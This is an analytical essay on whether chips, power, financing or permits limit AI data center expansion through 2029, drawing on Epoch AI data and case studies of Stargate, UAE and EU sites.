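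A gigawatt campus costs about $30 billion, mostly for servers, and few AI companies can pay that from their own revenue. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom has also promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt.

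Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders provided this money before construction began.

The interest rates give some idea of how much Anthropic needed the help. Lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost Anthropic about $660 million more a year. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that, because the lenders charging the lower rate are also repaid first. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so it could have afforded the difference.

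Lenders might not have supplied the whole $34.5 billion without Broadcom's support, since only 13% of it came without that support. Lenders arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue took off, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But this is a case study of one company with two very rich suppliers.

The same approach would be much harder at a larger scale. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. If each gigawatt needed $30 billion of supported debt, someone would have to back $600 billion. Lenders might accept weaker promises once Anthropic has made its payments for a few years, but by 2028 they won't have many years of payments to assess.

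Meanwhile, the largest technology companies are using up their cash. They spent $156 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026 and are on track to spend $770 billion in the full year and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI found that five of them were on track to have capital spending above their operating cash flow by the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building.

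Companies this profitable can borrow a great deal, so they aren't yet short of money, but the strain will get worse if spending keeps growing at its recent pace. Capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, growing about 60% a year. At that rate it would reach roughly $2 trillion in 2028, and lenders would have to be very confident in AI revenue to finance that.

The shortages of memory and money also make each other worse. Patel estimates that memory now takes 30% of large technology companies' capital spending. If its price doubled again, they would have to spend 30% more to buy the same amount of memory and the same number of chips.

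### How long a new chip factory takes

People who stress power limits can accept all of this and reply that the chip shortage is temporary, because companies can build more chip factories within a few years, while power lines and permits take longer. The waiting times partly support this argument.

| New supply | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|
| TSMC factory | 2 to 3 years |
| AI campus, in the fastest cases | Under 2 years |
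| Small gas plant | 18 to 24 months, probably longer now |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state |
| Large gas turbine ordered from GE Vernova today | About 5 years |

Building a chip factory takes less time than getting a large turbine and about as long as getting a quick grid connection. But developers who are short of power have several other options, such as using small turbines, accepting interruptible service or building in another state, while those short of advanced chips depend almost entirely on TSMC. TSMC can't open a new factory in less than about two years, whatever developers offer. Samsung and Intel are possible alternatives, but moving a chip design to a new manufacturer also takes years.

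TSMC is also cautious about building factories. Its capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT came out, and Stratechery blames this for the present shortage. Most of a chip factory's costs come before it sells anything, so an empty factory would be a disaster for TSMC, while a shortage mainly hurts its customers. Wei admitted that he was "very nervous" about whether demand would last. Stratechery argues that only serious competition would persuade TSMC to take more risk.

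TSMC has since become more willing to invest. Its capital spending was $41 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, up from the $52–56 billion it announced in January. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left that budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts' average forecast for its 2027 spending is about $75 billion (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). That would be an increase of about 20%, compared with at least 30% for the large technology companies that want the chips.

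Little of this money will help before 2028. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. Wei expects capacity to grow significantly in 2028 and 2029. Reports of the October call differ on supply before then. 박 wrote that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027, while 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, quoted Wei as saying he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink.

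A shortage of EUV machines could slow the expansion after that. According to the notes on Patel's interview, ASML makes about 70 a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030, when the world should have around 700. Making a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 machines, presumably over a year, so 700 could make 200 GW if they made nothing else. Even a quarter of them could make 50 GW a year, which is more than all the AI capacity now running. Lithography would therefore limit AI only if demand grew far beyond today's level and enough factories were ready to use the machines.

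The argument that power is the limit therefore looks weak for 2027 and much stronger for 2029. If TSMC's new factories open on time, many more chips will arrive in 2028 and 2029, and developers will need somewhere to run them. A company that waits until then to order a large turbine or apply for a grid connection will be years too late. Developers have to arrange electricity now for chips that don't exist yet, which also helps explain why they can talk constantly about power while TSMC is short of wafers.

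## Why developers spread sites and suppliers across countries

Some of the electricity for those future chips is outside the United States. OpenAI has a campus under construction in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and France, India and Britain are trying to attract AI data centers. Governments want computing capacity within their borders and under their own laws, and they offer land, power or customers in return. Developers want to avoid depending on a single grid, country, chip maker or equipment supplier.

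These motives can lead to different choices of site. A government may prefer a small, expensive data center at home to a large one abroad, while a developer hedging its risks wants a site that will keep running when its other sites fail.

### What sovereignty over a data center means

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. A country with strict data laws but no spare grid capacity has only legal sovereignty.

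| Part of sovereignty | OpenAI's campus in the UAE | The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Abu Dhabi | EU member states |
| Ownership | Led by G42, an Emirati AI company | Groups of companies, investors and public bodies |
| Legal control | Emirati law for the site, US export rules for the chips | EU law, plus US law where an operator is American |
| Supply chain | American chips | American chips |

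A country can host a data center without having sole legal authority over the data stored there. A data center in Germany may belong to an American company, and under the US CLOUD Act an American court can order that company to hand over data it stores there.

Host countries still benefit from having sites on their territory. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that a government can tax, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory. The paper compares large hosts to oil exporters. Even a single-digit share of the world's computing power would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch the machines off.

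Host countries attract developers in different ways. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at more than half a billion dollars for a 100-megawatt site. France has prepared 12 sites with land permits already in place, and four near power stations where a grid connection could be almost immediate. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a year's delay costs a similar site about $550 million. If France's sites save a developer a year, they are worth about as much as India's tax break and cost taxpayers far less.

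### The bargain with the UAE

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 GW, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). That phase, Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion. In return for access to Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

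The chips arrived slowly. The first licenses went only to American companies operating in the UAE, NDTV reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* then allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, replaced most of these limits.

| Date | Who could get advanced chips | Condition |
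|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | American companies in the UAE, including Oracle | The UAE first made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain, the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each | Both had to meet security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, without a license | G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again |

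A rack of 72 chips needs about 196 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips need roughly 95 megawatts, less than a tenth of the first phase's capacity. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), but only a "first batch" had reached it before the July rule.

The eight American companies include OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check that every end user is on the approved list, so G42 can't simply take delivery for an unapproved company.

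Renting out computing time over the internet is harder to police. A Just Security article argues that the old limits on Chinese customers' remote access were conditions of the export licenses, so they disappear when a shipment needs no license. The article found no new Emirati security commitments in exchange, and expected the policy to face more scrutiny if Congress changed hands, as it will in January. Two of its authors had also written a competing proposal to build in allied democracies, but the argument about remote access doesn't depend on it.

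By December 2026, G42's data center company had finished two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW and had begun commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That is 4% of the planned 5 GW. The full campus would use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so even this energy-rich country would need a lot of new supply.

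### Europe's gigafactories

The European plan is much smaller and has taken longer to start. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened the call for bids 13 months later (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It wants up to seven sites and will buy computing time from them, which gives investors a guaranteed customer.

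Each EU AI gigafactory should cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, €5 billion would buy about 190 megawatts. The whole program comes to €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of that was firm in July, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026). If all the money arrives, Europe will get a little over 1 GW, about the capacity of one large American campus, split across up to seven sites.

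EuroHPC plans to choose the winning AI gigafactory consortia in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months. But it has since extended one of the two deadlines in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) to February 2027, because member states needed more time to commit their money.

EuroHPC lists frontier training among the intended uses of the gigafactories. That looks unrealistic for a single site, since EPRI expects the largest runs to need 1–2 GW by 2028, five to ten times the capacity €5 billion would buy. The gigafactories would still be useful to European universities and companies that want to train smaller models or serve existing ones under European law.

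Building sites in Europe won't make it independent of American technology. The European Commission has signed letters of intent for AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the hardware, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A future American government could restrict those chips, and EU law could not prevent this.

### What the war in Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. A ceasefire was reached that month but later collapsed, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in the summer.

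Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April after what its author called relatively quick research, concluded that even a long war probably wouldn't derail the global buildout. It considered several ways the war could do damage:

- Gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia but not in the United States, whose export terminals were already full. That could kill some planned European and Asian sites, while American ones would be fine.
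- Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, but TSMC's power bill is under 3% of its revenue, so it could pay much more and keep making chips.
- The Gulf supplies a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, but chip makers can outbid most other buyers.
- Gulf data centers faced a medium to high risk, mostly because investors would see the region as dangerous even after the fighting ended.
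- Gulf money for AI faced the highest risk, because it comes from oil and gas exports.

Gulf investment may explain why developers went to the region. Epoch AI cites a researcher who found that power costs more in the UAE than in the United States, and it suggests that AI companies plan sites there partly to win over Gulf investors. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts Gulf commitments to US-linked technology at roughly $2.5 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the amount reaching AI is closer to tens of billions of dollars a year, while the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions in 2026. Losing Gulf investment would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic more than Google.

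Later news about the Gulf's big campus was worse than Epoch AI's April analysis suggested. In September, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the UAE was likely to replace the single 26-square-kilometer campus with a network of data centers around the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. The first phase would go ahead at the original site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The report relied on anonymous sources, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

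Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that it is misguided to treat the March strikes as the end of the Gulf's ambitions. The completion of the first two buildings supports this view. If the UAE split the remaining 4 GW into eight 500 MW sites, its capacity would be harder to attack, but the largest training run that fits on one site would be limited to 1 GW instead of 5 GW.

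### A coalition of hosts, or training at home

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies that would host AI data centers, speed up one another's investments and secure the supply chain together. Canada has hydropower, Australia has sun, and northern Europe has wind and a cool climate. If local opposition stopped construction in one country, developers could build in another. The proposal would also use export rules to steer chips toward members.

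In a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, the main difference between countries is how long a typical project takes from approval to first operation: 22 months in the UAE before the war, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices.

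The $550 million is about a quarter of the $2.1 billion a year that a developer would lose on 100,000 idle GPUs, valued at rental prices. It is lower because Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat most revenue as postponed rather than lost, and assume the developer can buy its chips later. Their estimate fits a company that can wait, but the higher one is more appropriate if the chips are already in a warehouse.

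The UAE ranks first but leads the United States by only 3.5%. A war that delayed construction by six months and made it slightly more expensive would put the UAE 1.7% behind. A one-year delay, 20% higher building costs and an insurance premium of 1% of capital costs would together put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place.

Even the pessimistic scenario may underestimate the cost of war insurance in the UAE. By one estimate the paper cites, it rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, insuring a $30 billion campus would cost $1.5 billion a year, five times what the scenario assumes.

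The model is more useful for inference than for frontier training, because 100 MW is too small for a frontier run, as the paper acknowledges. Germany's grid might be able to supply ten sites of that size sooner than one 1 GW site.

There are also serious reasons to keep training in the United States. A host government can switch off the machines, which makes hosting attractive to governments but puts the developer at risk. American officials have less authority over a foreign site, and Just Security warns that a model's weights, the numbers set during training, may become harder to protect. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

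A company that runs its model in data centers abroad puts a copy of the weights there. Keeping only training at home therefore protects unreleased models and training methods, but not the weights of models already in use overseas. A government mainly worried about theft would have to restrict foreign inference too, or require much better security at those sites.

Building in allied countries doesn't remove these risks, but those countries are less likely than the Gulf to be bombed, and they have more electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI data centers to use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Running 100 GW all year would take 876 terawatt-hours, slightly more than all the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

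### Transformers and batteries

A developer can build in five countries and still depend on the same factory. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and many critical parts come from China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this only briefly and don't measure it, so it's hard to know how much a trade dispute would slow construction. Buying from a South Korean company instead of a Chinese one wouldn't remove the risk if both use the same Chinese parts.

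Developers can cheaply reduce the risk of delays by ordering equipment such as transformers early from several makers and keeping spares. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, while a finished 1 GW campus loses about $250 million of value each month its chips sit idle.

Batteries are a bigger problem because China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells. A developer that uses solar panels and batteries instead of waiting for a grid connection may end up depending on Chinese factories rather than American utilities. Tariffs or export limits would then hurt those projects.

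### Using several kinds of chip

Developers have diversified their chip suppliers more visibly. Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans for 6 GW of AMD's GPUs and 10 GW of chips that it is designing with Broadcom. A second supplier gives a developer more bargaining power over price and access to chips that Nvidia does not allocate.

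This adds little to the world's total chip supply, because TSMC still makes nearly all of these chips. If Anthropic gets more TPUs, Google has probably taken wafers that another chip designer wanted. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would stop most production at once.

Using several chip designs also takes a lot of engineering. Each chip family has its own compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip. Engineers have to rewrite the small programs that do most of the arithmetic, and change how they divide a model among chips with different memory and network speeds. Then they must check that the model behaves the same way, because different chips can round numbers differently.

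Anthropic had trouble running Claude on several kinds of chip in August 2025, when a fault in the compiler for Google's TPUs, involving numbers of different precision, sometimes made the model skip the most likely next word. The fault affected inference, where each request runs on one kind of chip. Training one model on two kinds is harder because the chips have to stay synchronized.

A training run on chips of different speeds is fastest when each group gets work in proportion to its speed. In one hypothetical run, one group can process 2 million words a second, another can process 1 million, and each training step covers 6 million words. If each group gets half, the fast one finishes in 1.5 seconds and sits idle until the slow one finishes at 3 seconds. The run then processes 2 million words a second, the same as the fast group alone. If the fast group gets 4 million words and the slow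 group 2 million, both finish in 2 seconds and the run processes 3 million words a second. Engineers can divide the work this way, but they have to adjust the split whenever chips fail or slow down. It is usually simpler to give each run one kind of chip and use the others for experiments and inference.

Buying from several chip suppliers can also use up scarce power, since Trainium chips do about a third less computation per megawatt than Nvidia's GB200s. That tradeoff makes sense for a developer with spare power and too few GPUs, but not for one with a fixed grid connection and a choice of chips.

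### When a foreign site adds training capacity

As long as chips are the binding constraint, as they seem to be in 2026 and 2027, a new site abroad mostly changes where the chips go. Sending 100,000 GPUs to Abu Dhabi instead of Texas adds no computing power worldwide, unless the Texas site would have had to wait for electricity. Foreign sites should matter more in 2028 and 2029, when TSMC's new factories open and power becomes harder to find.

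Even then, most of them will be too small for frontier training on one campus. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have 1 GW at one site, which could be enough if G42 finishes it soon. France and Australia also have gigawatt-scale plans, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these at best to match what the leading companies built years earlier. The European gigafactories are mainly meant to support sovereignty and give local users access.

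Small foreign sites can still help training indirectly, by taking over inference. Suppose a company has 3 GW in the United States and uses 1 GW each for training, experiments and inference. If it moves all its inference to sites in Canada, Finland and Japan, it frees 1 GW at home and could double the power it uses for training. The company would need permission to keep copies of its model weights in those countries, and the freed gigawatt would have to be on one campus, or on several that can work together.

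## What the record of built and delayed sites shows

The views described so far disagree about what developers are short of, and each predicts something different about the sites themselves.

| If the main limit is | The record should contain |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Finished buildings without power, chips in storage, and long delays at sites that depend on a new line |
| Nothing for long, because money buys a way round | Sites that open close to schedule on expensive power |
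| Permission | Refused applications, and funded projects that stop while officials decide |
| Chips | Powered halls with few chips in them |

A finished building that isn't running may lack power or chips, and a satellite image won't show which. It is easier to check whether sites open on schedule.

### How fast the largest sites have grown

The best public record is the database kept by Epoch AI. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, and it has grown since. The researchers combine satellite images with permits and company statements. If nobody has disclosed a site's power, they usually estimate it from the cooling equipment, as they did for Horinger:

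*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat that doesn't come from the servers. At a Google building in Omaha, the size and number of the fans implied about 210 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch's model first gave 1.5 GW for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken condensers for cooling towers.

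A more serious weakness of the database for this question is that the researchers usually infer the number of chips from a site's power, so their figures can't show whether a hall is half empty or whether chips are sitting unused in a warehouse.

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. If the figure at one end of that period were off by a factor of 1.4, the doubling time could be as short as 8.5 months or as long as 12. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that power needs had doubled every year from 2019 to early 2025, when xAI's first Colossus led with 300 megawatts. The largest site now, Colossus 2, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Growth hasn't slowed in the years when executives were complaining about electricity, and it may have sped up.

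This is evidence against a hard ceiling on the size of sites, but developers might have grown faster with more power. EPRI projected that, without constraints, developers would want the power of the largest training run to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate is near the bottom of that range. If the top of the range is right, developers are falling behind what they want by about a fifth each year.

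Forecasts for individual sites give a more direct test. In June, Epoch AI published expected dates and capacities for dozens of sites. The table lists the six that it expected to be largest by late November. Selecting sites by forecast rather than by outcome avoids leaving out those that fell short.

| Site | June forecast for late November (H100-equivalents) | November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
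| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 0.99 million | Below 0.77 million |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.82 million | 0.82 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |

The six sites reached 86% of the forecast total even if Cedar Rapids had nothing running. That is a good result for an industry said to be short of power, but it was an easy test because most of the buildings were already up when the forecast was made five months earlier. Some of the changes may also be corrections by Epoch AI rather than real delays or speedups.

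### The Stargate sites

Stargate is the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power. Only Abilene had any capacity running, an estimated 0.3 GW.

| Site | Planned | Operating | Earlier date | Latest date | Reported cause of the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
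| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.9 GW confirmed, probably 1.2 GW | Complete by the third quarter of 2026 | November 2026 | None |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 0 | First building delivered in late 2026 | First building running in August 2027 | None specific to the site |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 0 | First delivery in the first half of 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | Air permits, then a gas pipeline |
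| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 0 | Delivery in the second half of 2027 | Full power between August 2028 and April 2029 | Review of a power line |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 0 | Complete by the end of 2028 | No change reported | None |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0 in July | 2027 | End of 2028 | None |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | 0 in April | 2027 | Unknown | None, though the town has banned future data centers |

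About an eighth of the planned capacity is running, all of it at one site. As of April, no other site with a known completion date was due to finish before the end of 2028, so the low share doesn't by itself mean the projects are late. For now, a better test is whether the first buildings are on time.

Abilene is the success, with its first building running 16 months after contractors began clearing land in May 2024. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the last two probably started in November, though Oracle has given no date for them. The slip in the table may not be a real delay. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says the researchers moved the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November after learning that less of the campus was running than they had thought.

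At Shackelford, the construction itself seems to be late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites state filings that list February 2027 as the first building's completion date, and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. The Texas pause on environmental permits can't explain the delay, because the pause began in September and those dates were public by July.

For now, the Shackelford site has its permits earlier than it needs them. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the site's power company got a permit on November 19 for 620 gas engines with 2,582 megawatts of capacity. The company's earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, would have covered roughly the first three buildings, which won't all be running until late 2027.

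Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives the end of 2028 as a deliberately cautious guess for Milam. Similar sites have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from cleared land to 1 GW, which would put Milam at 1 GW around the start of 2028.

### New Mexico and Wisconsin

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) uses permit files to trace a series of obstacles at the New Mexico site. The developers planned two gas plants and requested a separate limit for each, just below the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

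The fuel cells still need gas, and the new pipeline would cross state land. New Mexico's land commissioner refused the route in March and again in July. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pipeline company has moved the pipeline's opening from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027.

In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control may stop it from meeting its obligations. Rao (2026), in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks*, blamed officials' delays with the permits needed to power the site. Oracle can't cancel the lease, but the notice would let it keep paying a lower rent if the site opens late, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle insists the project is on schedule.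 The missing pipeline is better evidence of a delay than the notice, which a tenant might send just to protect itself.

The length of the delay is very uncertain. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029, partly because the pipeline company has sworn to federal regulators that no workable route avoids state land. If the commissioner's office relents and the pipeline opens in February, that forecast will be far too pessimistic.

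The Wisconsin site needs a high-voltage line, which the transmission company ATC can't build without approval from the state's Public Service Commission. The commission accepted ATC's application as complete in December 2025. ATC then added or replaced 564 documents, including new routes. On August 6 the commission revoked its acceptance (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*). ATC applied again in September (Kiefer, 2026, *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*).

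The research firm Aterio has worked out three schedules for the line, which 张 summarized. In the middle schedule, part of the power arrives in December 2027 and the rest in October 2028. *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the first part at 310 megawatts, about a quarter of the total.

Aterio's slowest schedule looks more realistic. The commission has taken almost a year to decide on comparable lines after accepting their applications. If it accepted this one in October 2026, it would decide in October 2027. After six months' notice and about a year of construction, the site would have full power in April 2029. Two buildings already have roofs, so the Port Washington campus may be finished before the line is, as the grid view predicts.

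But the delay at Port Washington can also be attributed to permits, since the line is waiting for a state commission's approval. So can the delay in New Mexico, where power is late because an official refused a pipeline. Together the two sites account for 3.5 GW, over a third of the Stargate plan, and all of that capacity could be classified as delayed by either power or permits.

To open sooner, the sites in New Mexico and Port Washington, Wisconsin, both needed faster consent, and Port Washington also needed an application that didn't keep changing. Oracle has ordered 2.8 GW of fuel cells for the New Mexico site, so more generating equipment wouldn't have helped there. In Wisconsin, Oracle has agreed to pay about $1.1 billion for equipment to stabilize the grid, but the extra money hasn't helped much.

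### The claim about half of 2026's capacity

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that developers had delayed or canceled about half of the American data center capacity planned for the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace this claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg used figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 and found only about 5 GW of it under construction. Other outlets then misreported the capacity not yet under construction as canceled.

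The 7 GW that developers hadn't started by April was very unlikely to open that year, because even Abilene's first building took 16 months. If Sightline's count was right, more than half of the announced capacity would very likely miss its date. The count doesn't show whether developers had canceled any of it, or had ever seriously planned to open it in 2026.

The count also looks too low. Knuhtsen and colleagues found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone, though some of that may be due after 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset, so a check from another source is useful. The five largest American sites have added about 2.1 GW of IT power since early April, or 2.6 to 3 GW with cooling, by a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures. If the count were right, those five sites would account for more than half of everything under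 construction in the country for 2026, which would be surprising.

Two other estimates seem to conflict. Tom's Hardware reported in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* that SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, estimated that about 40% of the sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late. But over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the cloud companies' own sites in North America and by less than 5% for sites those companies rent.

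Both can be right because SynMax compared sites with the dates developers had announced, while SemiAnalysis compared its forecast with its own earlier forecast, which already assumed that many developers would be late. The SemiAnalysis forecast could therefore stay stable even if many sites opened later than their developers had promised. SynMax also counted sites rather than capacity, so a small site that opens four months late weighs as much as a gigawatt campus.

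For frontier training, it appears that developers' dates are often months too early but that most of the capacity under serious construction still comes online. The claim that half of the year's frontier training capacity has disappeared is wrong.

### Idle chips, powered land and workers

Buyers may have had 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents not yet installed at the end of 2025, which would need 3 to 6 GW of IT power at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200. But the chip estimate is based on an assumed installation delay, and there seems to be no public count of chips in warehouses. Nadella's remark about chips he couldn't plug in is still the best direct evidence, and it is about a year old.

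GPU rental prices can't be used to tell a shortage of power from a shortage of chips, but the market for land gives slightly better evidence. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that do very well by selling or leasing sites that already have a grid connection. When OpenAI decided not to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took a 900-megawatt site next door. Large developers clearly want land with power, but without a series of prices it is hard to say how much extra they pay for it.

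Companies with cash can keep building despite equipment shortages, while smaller ones wait. Manufacturers quote delivery times of three to five years for one small transformer part, and buyers of on-site power systems often pay 10–15% up front to hold a place in line. Some companies also buy from Chinese manufacturers, though they rarely admit it in public.

Workers are scarce as well. About 5,000 people were working through the night to finish Abilene, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*, and contractors there have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. If the other six Stargate sites needed as many people per gigawatt at the same time, they would employ about 35,000. However, the announcement for the Michigan site mentions only around 700 union tradespeople (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*).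 The Abilene and Michigan figures may count different trades or stages of work, so the total for the six sites could be much lower than 35,000.

Higher pay can draw workers from other states, and factory-made sections reduce the work on site. A labor shortage therefore probably makes sites more expensive and somewhat late, but doesn't limit the number of sites for years. The shortage would get worse if many campuses reached their busiest stage together, which could happen with the Stargate sites because most are due to finish in late 2028.

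Some delays come from ordinary construction problems, which play little part in any of the four views. At a data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, a developer with no American track record planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. It took 10 or 11, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than putting up the building. That is still very fast, but anyone forecasting from the original schedule would count it as a serious delay.

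### Projects that exaggerate the delays and sites nobody counts

The record looks worse if it counts projects from the day they are announced. Announcing a campus costs almost nothing, so a list of announcements includes many projects that were never likely to open on time. Fermi told investors that it would have 1 GW of power by the end of 2026 on a campus that might eventually reach 17 GW, but Cleanview found that Fermi hadn't begun the first buildings. At Cloudburst, another Texas site, the developer promised 50 MW for 2026, but some lists gave the full 1.2 GW for that year, an error that adds more than 1 GW of false delay to the record.

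Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a good chance of being finished. This excludes unrealistic proposals, but also serious projects that a utility or a county board stopped early.

Suppose developers want 20 sites. They drop 8 before announcing them because the utility can't promise power. Of the 12 they announce, local boards refuse 4 and the other 8 open on time. A list of construction sites would show no failures, and a list of announcements would show that a third had failed. Neither would show that the developers got only 40% of the sites they wanted, or that the grid was the main cause.

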